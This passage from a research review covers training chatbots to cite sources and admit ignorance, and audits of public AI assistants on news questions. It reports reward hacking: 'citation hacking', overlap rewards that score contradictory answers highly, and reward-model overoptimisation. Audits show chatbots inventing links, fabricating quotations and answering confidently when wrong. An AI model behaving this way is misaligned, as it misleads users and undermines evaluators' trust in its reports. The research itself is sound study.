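All three labels serve the attribution rule, but the FaithDial results show that they work against the conversation rule by making responses less cooperative. On Wizard of Wikipedia, control tokens cut T5's hallucination rate from 55.8% to 44.2% but lowered cooperativeness from 2.97 to 1.97. On FaithDial, they cut hallucination by only 2.4 points while cooperativeness fell from 3.63 to 2.55, so there is little reason to use them once the data is clean.

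In their own study, Rashkin and colleagues found a much smaller downside, the slight drop in relevance described earlier. Their raters judged whether a reply was natural in context, which is an easier standard to meet than being cooperative. The FaithDial team also had to rebuild the method from its description because the code wasn't public.

The control token for impersonal replies may also discourage models from admitting ignorance. FaithDial did not test this, since neither of the two models it evaluated on unanswerable questions used control tokens.

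### Learning to look things up

Google trained LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, to imitate paid workers who used a search tool to research the factual claims in conversations (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). According to the news site The Decoder, the training set included 4,000 dialogues in which workers sent queries to an outside source and used the results to adapt LaMDA's replies, and another 1,000 in which people rated queries that LaMDA had written.

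The signal here is a demonstration of how to find support, and it mainly serves the attribution rule. The researchers measured two things:

groundedness = (replies with claims that authoritative sources support) / (replies with claims about the world)

informativeness = (replies with claims that authoritative sources support) / (all replies).

Suppose 40 of 100 replies make claims and sources support 30 of them. Groundedness is 75% and informativeness is 30%. If the model becomes cautious and makes claims in only 10 replies, all supported, groundedness rises to 100% but informativeness falls to 10%, a drop that a developer who tracked only groundedness would miss.

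Making the model larger improved the general quality of its conversation much more than its groundedness. Fine-tuning improved groundedness significantly, but not to the level of the human workers.

### GopherCite's ratings

DeepMind trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, on ratings of its own answers (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). The model answered questions from Google results and quoted its evidence word for word. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether the quotation fully supported it. They also chose the better of two answers.

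Both ratings matter because a source can support an answer that doesn't address the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the system replied that they are the only fruit that do, and quoted a page that said so. Raters accepted the quote as support but rejected the answer because it didn't explain why.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on answers that had passed both tests. They then trained a smaller model, the reward model, on about 33,000 rated pairs to predict which answer people would prefer. They used its score for reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write high-scoring answers, and for selecting the highest-scoring of many answers to the same question. The table shows how often raters found the final answer both supported and plausible.

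| Method | Short factual questions | Questions that need an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several answers | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Each column covers only about 120 questions, and the margins of error are six to eight points. Even so, choosing among many answers clearly helped. Human-written reference answers scored 83.5% on the short questions.

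GopherCite could also decline to answer, replacing its best answer with "I don't know" if that answer's score fell below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its short answers and more than 80% of its explanations were supported and plausible.

The researchers trained the model itself always to answer, so it did not learn to admit ignorance. A developer can change the separate threshold without retraining the model. But the reward model receives only the question, the answer and the quotation, so it can't distinguish between an answer missing from the documents and one the system overlooked. The user also gets only "I don't know", with no next step.

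### Training citation and abstention together

More recent methods train a model to cite and to abstain at the same time. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, built a set of 19,000 questions for this purpose, called Trust-Align. Each question comes with documents, a good reply, r⁺, and a bad reply, r⁻. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

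L = −log σ(β log [p(r⁺) / p₀(r⁺)] − β log [p(r⁻) / p₀(r⁻)]).

Here p is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the model favours the good reply over the bad one more strongly than it did at the start.

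The researchers collected bad replies by fine-tuning a small model, running it on about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents, and keeping its worst failures. These were inaccurate answers, answers to unanswerable questions, abstentions on answerable ones, redundant citations, and citations that didn't support the claim. They made questions unanswerable by supplying documents that resembled the relevant ones but didn't contain the answer.

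The results for LLaMA-3-8B on a test set of 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable questions show how each kind of training changes the balance between answering and abstaining. The two error rates can be calculated from the scores Song and colleagues published.

| Method | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worked examples in the prompt | 98% | 0.3% | 86.5 |
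| FRONT, an earlier method for training citation | 0.2% | 98% | 66.1 |
| Trust-Align without unanswerable questions | 0% | 100% | 81.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 20% | 49% | 81.0 |
| Full Trust-Align | 32% | 35% | 88.3 |

A model trained without examples of good abstentions doesn't learn to abstain, even if it learns to cite well. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data solved that problem and also improved the citations. But compared with supervised fine-tuning, the full method prevented 46 answers to unanswerable questions while causing 73 more abstentions on answerable ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

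The researchers also removed groups of bad replies to test whether each had a separate effect. With a different model, LLaMA-2-7B, citation F1 fell from 83.9 to 81.5 without the examples of bad citations, to 81.2 without the inaccurate answers, and to 81.9 without the examples of bad abstention or overconfidence. Each group therefore seems useful, but there is little sign that models learn to cite from the examples of bad citations in particular.

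Trust-Align also teaches only half of FaithDial's rule on ignorance, because it trains models to respond to unanswerable questions with a stock apology that offers no next step.

### Rewards for citation and abstention

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score what the model writes, but not an example reply to imitate. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward for agents that search in several steps. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention a fixed amount in between. This amount works like the confidence threshold t described earlier.

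This reward gives the model little guidance on long searches, because it arrives only at the end and doesn't show which step went wrong. The method therefore adds a citation reward, for which a language model judges, from 0 to 1, whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. The training compares several attempts at the same question and rescales each part of the reward within that group, so that no part dominates because its numbers are larger. Citation coverage then gets extra weight, so a well-cited wrong answer may score higher than a correct answer with poor citations.

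*GRACE* (2026) uses reference answers instead of a judge to compute the reward. A reply in the wrong format gets nothing, and one that takes the wrong path gets credit only for its format. When the model correctly chooses to answer from evidence, it also gets credit for how closely its quoted evidence and its answer match the references. When the alternative path is correct, the reward checks only that the model took it, not what the reply says, so it can't teach a model to follow an admission of ignorance with something useful.

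The danger of rewarding abstention too often is clearest in an experiment that involved no sources. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy*, trained models on mathematics and programming problems that a user reveals piece by piece. In some training conversations, they withheld part of the problem and rewarded the model for writing "Abstain", while in the rest they rewarded a correct solution. They varied the share of conversations in which they withheld part of the problem.

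| Share with a missing piece (Qwen3-1.7B) | Abstention score | Performance retained |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 0% | 17.4 | 64.3 |
| 10% | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| 20% | 69.5 | 70.8 |
| 30% | 72.8 | 62.6 |
| 40% | 80.3 | 47.1 |
| 50% | 92.8 | 27.4 |

The abstention score is the percentage of unsolvable problems on which the model abstained. "Performance retained" is the model's accuracy when the problem arrives in pieces, as a percentage of its accuracy when the whole problem arrives at once. The tests covered mathematics, programming, database queries and calls to other software.

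Including a small share of unsolvable problems in training improved both scores, probably because the model stopped guessing before it had the whole problem. Increasing the share from 10% to 50% raised the abstention score from 68.4 to 92.8 but cut the performance retained from 71.9 to 27.4. Li and colleagues explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems, so a model trained on too many unsolvable problems starts to abstain from everything. The loss of accuracy could be even larger, because performance retained is a ratio and would not reflect any fall in accuracy on complete problems.

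A chatbot that answers from sources faces a similar choice, since it must also detect missing information. But it would be wrong to apply the best share of 10% here, because these problems lack a piece that the user is about to supply, whereas a help page may never contain the answer. Retrieved text can also look relevant without containing enough to answer the question.

The experiment also gives some reason to prefer reinforcement learning to imitation. Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the abstention score of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 33.5 to 49.0, while reinforcement learning raised it to 73.4. Imitation left retained performance almost unchanged at 62.7, and reinforcement learning raised it to 75.1.

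### Instructions without training

Prompting takes far fewer resources than training, but its effect on small models is erratic. On the test set where LLaMA-3-8B abstained almost every time, Song and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B, given the same kind of prompt, answered 92% of the questions, although only 64% were answerable. Prompting also did worse than training for GopherCite. On questions that need an explanation, the best prompted version of the underlying model gave a supported and plausible answer 42.1% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the best trained system.

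Prompts work better with stronger models. On a set of expert-written questions that Trust-Align's training did not include, GPT-4 with a prompt scored 54.7 on an overall measure that averages correctness, abstention and citation, and LLaMA-3-8B with Trust-Align scored 54.9. The two models made opposite errors, however. The published scores imply that GPT-4 answered about 64% of the unanswerable questions and abstained on about 10% of the answerable ones. The trained model had learned caution on a different kind of question and was far too cautious on these. It answered only about 7% of the unanswerable questions but abstained on about 62% of the answerable ones.

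These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones follow instructions better. Some models tested on MTRAG-UN admitted ignorance fairly reliably with only an instruction, at least when they received no passages. A developer with a strong current model should therefore test how well prompting works before paying for training.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

Rewarding citation coverage can lead a model to cite documents it doesn't need. If an agent retrieves five documents and needs two, it still gets full coverage by citing all five. *To Answer or to Abstain* calls this "citation hacking" and has the judge apply a penalty of up to 1 for irrelevant citations. Redundant citations are common even without such a reward. They appeared in about 12,700 of the 41,000 faulty replies that Song and colleagues collected. Testers can detect them by comparing citation precision before and after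 training, since citation recall alone won't reveal them.

Rewards based on shared wording have a different weakness in that they can give a high score to an answer that contradicts the reference. *GRACE* measures overlap with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference answer is "The bridge did not close in 1931" and the model writes "The bridge did close in 1931". All six of the model's words appear in the same order in the seven-word reference, so the usual F1 version of ROUGE-L gives the answer 92%. Such a reward also favours copying over paraphrase, as control tokens do, so testers should check how much of a reply is copied from K.

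A judge that reads for meaning can still reward empty replies. Thoppilan and colleagues, who developed LaMDA, mention a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". People rated 70% of its replies as sensible, a higher share than for some large dialogue models. The LaMDA team therefore also asked whether a reply was specific to the conversation.

Even a reward model trained on careful human ratings becomes less reliable when a system optimises hard against it. After reinforcement learning, GopherCite's explanations became less plausible as the system chose from more candidates, even though the chosen answers received higher scores from the reward model. This is probably because a larger pool contains more answers that the reward model overrates, and the system picks those. Menick and colleagues detected the decline because they asked raters about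 plausibility separately from support.

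## Rules written for public assistants, and audits of their behaviour

FaithDial's rules are meant for a chatbot whose developer supplies the source. Public assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot take questions on almost anything, find their own web pages, and can fall back on what their models learned in training. Their developers have published their own rules, and broadcasters, a tribunal and a regulator have added demands. Several organisations have tested how the assistants behave, mostly on questions about the news.

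### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. The default behaviours in the first version, from May 2024, included "express uncertainty" and "ask clarifying questions when necessary", as Zvi lists them in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. That version also ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
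3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI's order, like the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues, ranks abstention above a wrong answer and below a right one. But a ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should answer, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. All three sets of scores below follow OpenAI's order, but the best choice is different under each.

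| Confident right | Hedged right | No answer | Hedged wrong | Confident wrong | Best choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Answer confidently (0.4 points on average) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −6 | Hedge (0.2) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −6 | Don't answer (0) |

The ranking also differs from FaithDial's rules because a true statement can rank as the best outcome even if no source supports it. Its single "no answer" category covers both a bare "I don't know" and a full fallback with a phone number.

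The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists ways to limit the harm from factual mistakes, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. Much of the document concerns whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system-level rules, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Below these are guidelines that context alone can override. Web pages and other search results have no authority, so a model should ignore any commands they contain unless it has a higher-level instruction to follow them.

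This arrangement allows the attribution rule but doesn't require it. If the bicycle shop in the earlier example tells its chatbot to answer only from the shop's web page, that developer instruction outranks a customer's request for a guess about Sunday. Without such an instruction, the model may answer from memory. Under the spec, a model that can't carry out an instruction should also say so explicitly and then attempt the remaining ones, which resembles FaithDial's rule on ignorance. For example, if a user asks for the opening times and the phone number but the model can't provide the times, it should say so and still give the phone number.

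While the FaithDial bot should encourage further discussion, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A follow-up question can help the user or just keep them on the site, and a company that measured success by the length of conversations would have reason to end every reply with one.

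In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be truthful and calibrated. Being truthful means sincerely asserting only what it believes to be true, and being calibrated means acknowledging uncertainty or lack of knowledge and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Its confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where these conflict with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Such a model might depart from K if it had good reason to think K wrong, which FaithDial's bot may not do. Anthropic also asks Claude to volunteer information that the user would probably want. This is the closest either company comes to the second half of FaithDial's ignorance rule, although the extra information doesn't have to come from a source.

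Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so only tests can show how the assistants behave.

### What broadcasters want from an answer about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC have written a more detailed account of a good answer. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, ask four questions of a reply to a news question:

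- **Accuracy.** Is the information correct, and do quotations match the source word for word?
- **Context.** Does the reply include the facts and viewpoints that a user needs, and convey how certain each statement is?
- **Opinion and fact.** Is it clear which is which, and whose opinion it is?
- **Sourcing.** Does the reply show accurately where its information comes from?

Under the toolkit, a reply can fail on accuracy either because it is false or because it misreports the page it cites. Copilot, for example, wrote that NATO had 30 members and cited a Canadian news story from 2023 that supported this. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the number to 32, so the reply failed even though it would have passed an attribution check.

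The toolkit is more lenient than the usual citation scores in that it requires sources only for key claims, whereas Liu and colleagues wanted support even for "The Pope is Catholic". It is stricter in that the user must be able to open and read the source, so a page behind a paywall or in another language counts as a failure. The number of sources also matters. When asked how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, Perplexity appended 19 links but referred to only three of them in its answer. Citation precision would not reflect the other 16 if it were scored only on citations attached to claims.

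Several of the failures described in the toolkit concern admissions of ignorance. Perplexity told one user that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had nothing on why people hate Tesla, when RTP had published relevant articles. In another case, Perplexity found no mention in a Georgian broadcaster's material of Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and took this as grounds to conclude that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not made one.

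A correction can also be wrong. Several broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had been stuck there for nine months on a mission planned to last eight days. Gemini told RTP that this was "a misconception" and suggested that the user might have got the idea from science fiction films. It gave no source for this factual claim.

The toolkit leaves out most of the conversation rule. It covers tone and language, and it treats sycophancy (saying what the user seems to want to hear) as a fault, but it doesn't include following up on what the user said or offering a next step when the assistant can't answer. A curt "the sources don't cover this" could therefore satisfy the toolkit and still fail FaithDial's rule. The omission is understandable in a guide by broadcasters, whose own reports aren't conversations.

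### Responsibility for what a chatbot tells a customer

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if he had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page on the same website that said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

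In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

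The chatbot's answer was an unusually clear breach of the attribution rule, because the page it cited contradicted its claim. The tribunal held the airline liable despite the citation. This fits the evidence that few people open the links they are given, and it means that a company can't use a citation to pass the duty of checking to the customer. The decision also goes further than the attribution rule, because the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate. A chatbot that faithfully repeated a mistaken web page could presumably expose its owner to a similar claim. However, a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and a company answering questions about its own prices is in a different position from a search assistant summarising other people's pages.

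### The British rule on Google's AI answers

On 3 June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a "conduct requirement" on Google that governs how it treats the publishers its AI draws on. According to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI, and must explain clearly how it uses that content. The rule covers search features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode (CMA, *Publisher CR final decision*) and broader AI services. The law firm Steptoe, in *The tiger awakes*, describes it as the first requirement the CMA has imposed under its new powers over digital markets.

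Newstex's *What the CMA's new Google rules mean for content licensing* says the rule also requires Google to attribute search content clearly and accurately in general search, and to give users a clear way to reach it. "Attribute" here means naming and linking to the publisher, which is closer to citation than to attribution in FaithDial's sense. An AI answer that misreports an article could still meet this duty by linking to the right newspaper, unless the CMA takes "accurately" to cover what the answer says. Newstex's wording limits the duty to general search, so an answer in the separate Gemini app may fall outside it.

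The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and another three months to add controls for individual pages. It also bars Google from ranking publishers lower in the rest of search for withholding their content.

These controls change which sources a chatbot can answer from. If a newspaper withdraws its articles from AI answers, the assistant must either find the same facts elsewhere or admit that it doesn't have them. The rule gives Google no particular incentive to have the assistant admit it.

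### The Tow Center's test of search tools

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published one of the simplest audits in March 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose an excerpt from each article that, when pasted into Google, returned the original among the top three results. They then gave the 200 excerpts to eight AI search tools and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and its paid Pro version, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini, and two versions of Grok.

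Together the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Many links were invented or broken, including 154 of the 200 that Grok 3 gave.

Except for Copilot, the chatbots seldom admitted that they had failed to find an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its replies, and it never declined to answer. Most of its mistakes were of the kind that OpenAI itself ranks as worst. Copilot declined more queries than it answered.

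The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more articles correctly than their free counterparts but also gave more wrong answers, because they less often declined to answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised.

The task is narrow. Few people paste in a paragraph and ask who published it, and the result doesn't show how often the same tools would misreport an article they had found. But every query had one correct answer that an ordinary search could find, so the scoring is hard to dispute.

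### The EBU and BBC study

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) examined more typical questions. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences and ranged from "Is Türkiye in the EU?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's material where possible. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to the broadcaster's content.

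They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least one issue of any size in 81%. The toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

| Share of answers with a significant issue | Any kind | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

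The 45% can include answers that were entirely true, because citing nothing could count as a significant sourcing issue. Significant accuracy issues affected 20% of answers, and the rates for the four assistants were similar, at 18% to 22%. Gemini got facts wrong about as often as the others but was far worse at showing where its information came from.

Some of the inaccuracies were basic. In late May 2025, three assistants told Finnish or Dutch broadcasters that Francis was the Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot said this in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

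Quotations were a particular weakness. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant issues with the quotation. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed three quotations to the union and the city council. Two did not appear in the cited articles, and the third changed "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" into "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". A system that enforces exact quotation, as FullCite can, would have prevented all three errors.

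The share of problem answers also depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war, 47% on the death toll in Myanmar, and only 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. When a story changes quickly, many pages about it are correct when published but soon out of date, and the assistants often combined figures from different dates.

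The BBC had run a similar test on its own content in December 2024, which gives a rough measure of progress.

| BBC answers | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion confused with fact | 12% | 3% |
| Refusals | 13 | 1 |

The drop from 51% to 37% is too large to be due to chance, though the methods differed slightly between the two rounds. The smaller drop in accuracy issues could be due to chance.

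Across all 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the first BBC round. The EBU and BBC take the decline as a sign that assistants are now more likely to attempt an answer, whether or not they can give a good one. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini did not give "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'".

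The complaint is reasonable, but the refusal rate is weak evidence for it because it counts abstentions together with refusals made for other reasons. For example, Copilot declined to tell the Norwegian broadcaster NRK about a doctor accused of abusing patients because the subject was "off-limits". The toolkit treats such refusals as failures and says they generally come from restrictions set by the company. Twelve of the 13 refusals in the first round came from Gemini, so a change in one company's restrictions could account for most of the fall. A fall for that reason could even be an improvement.

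### Audits of newer models

The figures from 2025 describe products that their makers have since replaced. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the EBU and BBC study, and Gemini's on 2.5 Flash. The broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the 45% figure from the year before. The evidence on newer models comes from tests that used other methods.

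The largest of these audits, reported in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), ran from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's stories on six regional BBC News services and put them to six chatbots. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 (about 12%) were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%.

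Accuracy was 79.3% for questions in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. The researchers attributed this to search rather than the models' command of Hindi. When the chatbots had the right article, they almost always read it correctly, but for Hindi questions they often retrieved an English page on the same subject. When asked about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which the BBC's Hindi article gave as 7%, one chatbot found an English-language industry site with a figure of 10% to 12% and answered 10%.

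Such substitutions made up 32.7% of all the errors, and outright failures to find relevant material another 38.8%. The fault in a substitution is that the user asked about one thing and got a figure for something slightly different, with little or no sign of the change. A substitution doesn't necessarily break the attribution rule, since the answer may agree with the page the chatbot found.

The researchers also tested questions with a subtle false premise, such as a statement attributed to the wrong person. The four models in this test scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered questions, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. For three of the models, the researchers report how often the model noticed the false premise as well as how often it answered correctly.

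| Model | Flagged the false premise | Gave the right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

Models evidently didn't always deal with the problems they noticed, which earlier work on reasoning models also found. Grok 4 did better than its detection rate would suggest because its search often found the correct facts anyway. The figures are hard to apply to conversation, though, because a multiple-choice score depends on the option chosen. In a conversation, a chatbot that replied "she didn't say that, but here is who did" would have served the user well.

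Multiple-choice questions are also easier than open ones. When the researchers asked for free answers, accuracy was 16% to 17% lower.

**Propaganda and false claims.** Tests that start from a false story show mixed progress. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests ten leading AI tools on a catalogue of false claims. The tools declined to respond to 31% of prompts in August 2024 and to none in August 2025, as the EBU and BBC note, while the share of replies with false information nearly doubled. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that, between those dates, developers had updated the chatbots to answer more prompts and had given them access to the web. These changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also spread more misinformation.

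Results were better a year later, when the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard ran a test using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to pass falsehoods on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The two tests used different prompts, so they don't measure the size of any improvement, but they suggest that a chatbot can stop declining questions without repeating whatever it finds.

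Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that it had found 39 major errors over five months of asking several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some of the errors came after Full Fact had published a correction, so an accurate source was available. The number isn't an error rate, and all the questions concerned material that had already misled people. Full Fact also used the models through developer interfaces, which may not search or respond in the same way as the public apps.

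In October 2026 the charity published the first results of a broader test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. For ten weeks its staff put the same questions to leading models every day. They analysed the answers to 22 of these questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was transparency, meaning whether the chatbot conveys uncertainty, cites good sources and acknowledges its limits. This covers much of FaithDial's rules on attribution and ignorance.

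Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive subjects. The most common faults were presenting old information as current and giving a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all four nations. The models also named their sources inconsistently.

Auditors who ask a chatbot the same question every day can catch inconsistent answers that they would miss by asking once. If the chatbot answers wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, a single test would record a fail or a pass depending on the day. Monday's correct answer also doesn't help a user who asked on Sunday.

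### Objections to the audits

The organisations behind several of these tests have an interest in the result. Publishers lose readers when an assistant answers in their place, and the EBU and BBC use their findings to argue for regulation. The journalists in their study also judged answers that drew on their own employers' work, which may have made them more likely to call a change of wording significant. One journalist rated it as serious that ChatGPT said a French politician lacked "experience" when the source said "preparation".

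The journalists' knowledge of the material also helped, because someone who knows a story can spot an altered quotation that an outsider would miss. Many of the errors, such as naming the wrong Pope, don't depend on anyone's judgement. Organisations outside the news industry have found similar faults. Which?, a British consumer group, tested six AI tools on 40 questions and found Copilot wrongly telling travellers that they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. The Open Data Institute checked chatbots against the British government's website, using more than 22,000 invented questions from citizens, and raised concerns about their reliability. So the bias probably affects the exact percentages more than the conclusion that errors were common.

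A related weakness is the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material. Most users don't give such an instruction, and it encourages a kind of error that would otherwise be rare. Gemini several times credited a broadcaster with claims for which it linked to another outlet or gave no link. Some of the sourcing errors behind its 72% figure may come from failed attempts to follow the instruction.

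The EBU and BBC tested only free versions because most people use those, so this objection carries less weight. The BBC's first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and its results were worse than those of the free versions six months later. In the Tow Center's test, paid tools gave more right answers than free ones, but also more wrong answers. Neither comparison rules out that a paid version available today would do much better than a free one.

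The questions may have been unfairly hard in some audits but not in others. NewsGuard and Full Fact's August trial deliberately chose falsehoods, so their results are a poor guide to everyday use. The Stanford questions asked for exact figures and names from stories published the same day, which are hard for a search engine to find. Some chatbots were at a further disadvantage because the BBC restricts automated access to its site. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The researchers suspect this reflects which companies respect the restrictions as much as how well their search works. The EBU and BBC questions, by contrast, came from audiences and included some very easy ones.

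A more serious limitation for testing the rule on ignorance is that nearly all the questions had answers. In the Tow Center's test the article always existed, and a competent journalist could have answered most of the broadcasters' questions. Assistants should therefore rarely decline such questions, and the problem is the wrong answers they gave instead of admitting ignorance. To check whether an assistant admits ignorance at the right times, an auditor would have to include questions that no available page answers, as MTRAG-UN does.

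## How far following the rules makes a chatbot truthful

Dziri and colleagues call a bot "truthful" if its information is attributable to K, although none of FaithDial's rules requires K to be right. Rashkin and colleagues are more cautious and avoid judging whether a statement is factual, because that would also require measuring the source's quality. They assume that a working system may choose its sources for their trustworthiness.

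### Supported claims and true claims

The bicycle shop's web page gives a phone number and weekday hours of 9 am to 5 pm. Suppose the number is correct, but the shop now closes at 4 pm. Suppose also that the shop opens at 10 am on Saturday and is closed on Sunday, and the page mentions neither.

| Reply | Does the page support it? | Is it true? | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can call the shop on 555 0142. | Yes | Yes | The bot may say this |
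| The shop closes at 5 pm on weekdays. | Yes | No | The bot may say this |
| The shop opens at 10 am on Saturday. | No | Yes | The bot must admit ignorance instead |
| The shop opens at 10 am on Sunday. | No | No | The bot must admit ignorance instead |

The attribution rule allows both the correct phone number and the outdated closing time. The ignorance rule doesn't stop the bot from giving the outdated time either, because the page does contain an answer. If the bot admits ignorance about the weekend, the user misses a correct answer about Saturday but avoids a wasted trip on Sunday. The conversation rule affects only how the bot phrases its reply, not whether the reply is true.

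### A standard based on negligence

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose a standard that refers to the world instead of to a source. They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then it believes S.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, then S is true.

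A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. Attribution can also make a chatbot truthful, regardless of what the model believes. If a chatbot states only what its source K supports, and everything K supports is true, then everything the chatbot states is true. FaithDial's attribution rule requires only that K support what the chatbot states, so someone still has to make sure that K is accurate.

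No system can always be right, so Evans and colleagues would penalise only "negligent suspected falsehoods". A suspected falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, and it is negligent if an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The judgement depends on the information the system had, how well AI of the time can understand the topic, and the field's standards of evidence, but not on why the system made the statement. A mistake that was excusable in 2021 may be negligent now because AI has improved.

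Evans and colleagues' larger aim is "broad truthfulness", which also means not misleading people with true statements, being clear, informative and mostly cooperative, and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. FaithDial's rules on keeping the conversation going and admitting ignorance serve this aim. But Evans and colleagues consider broad truthfulness too vague to enforce, so they base their standard on falsehoods alone.

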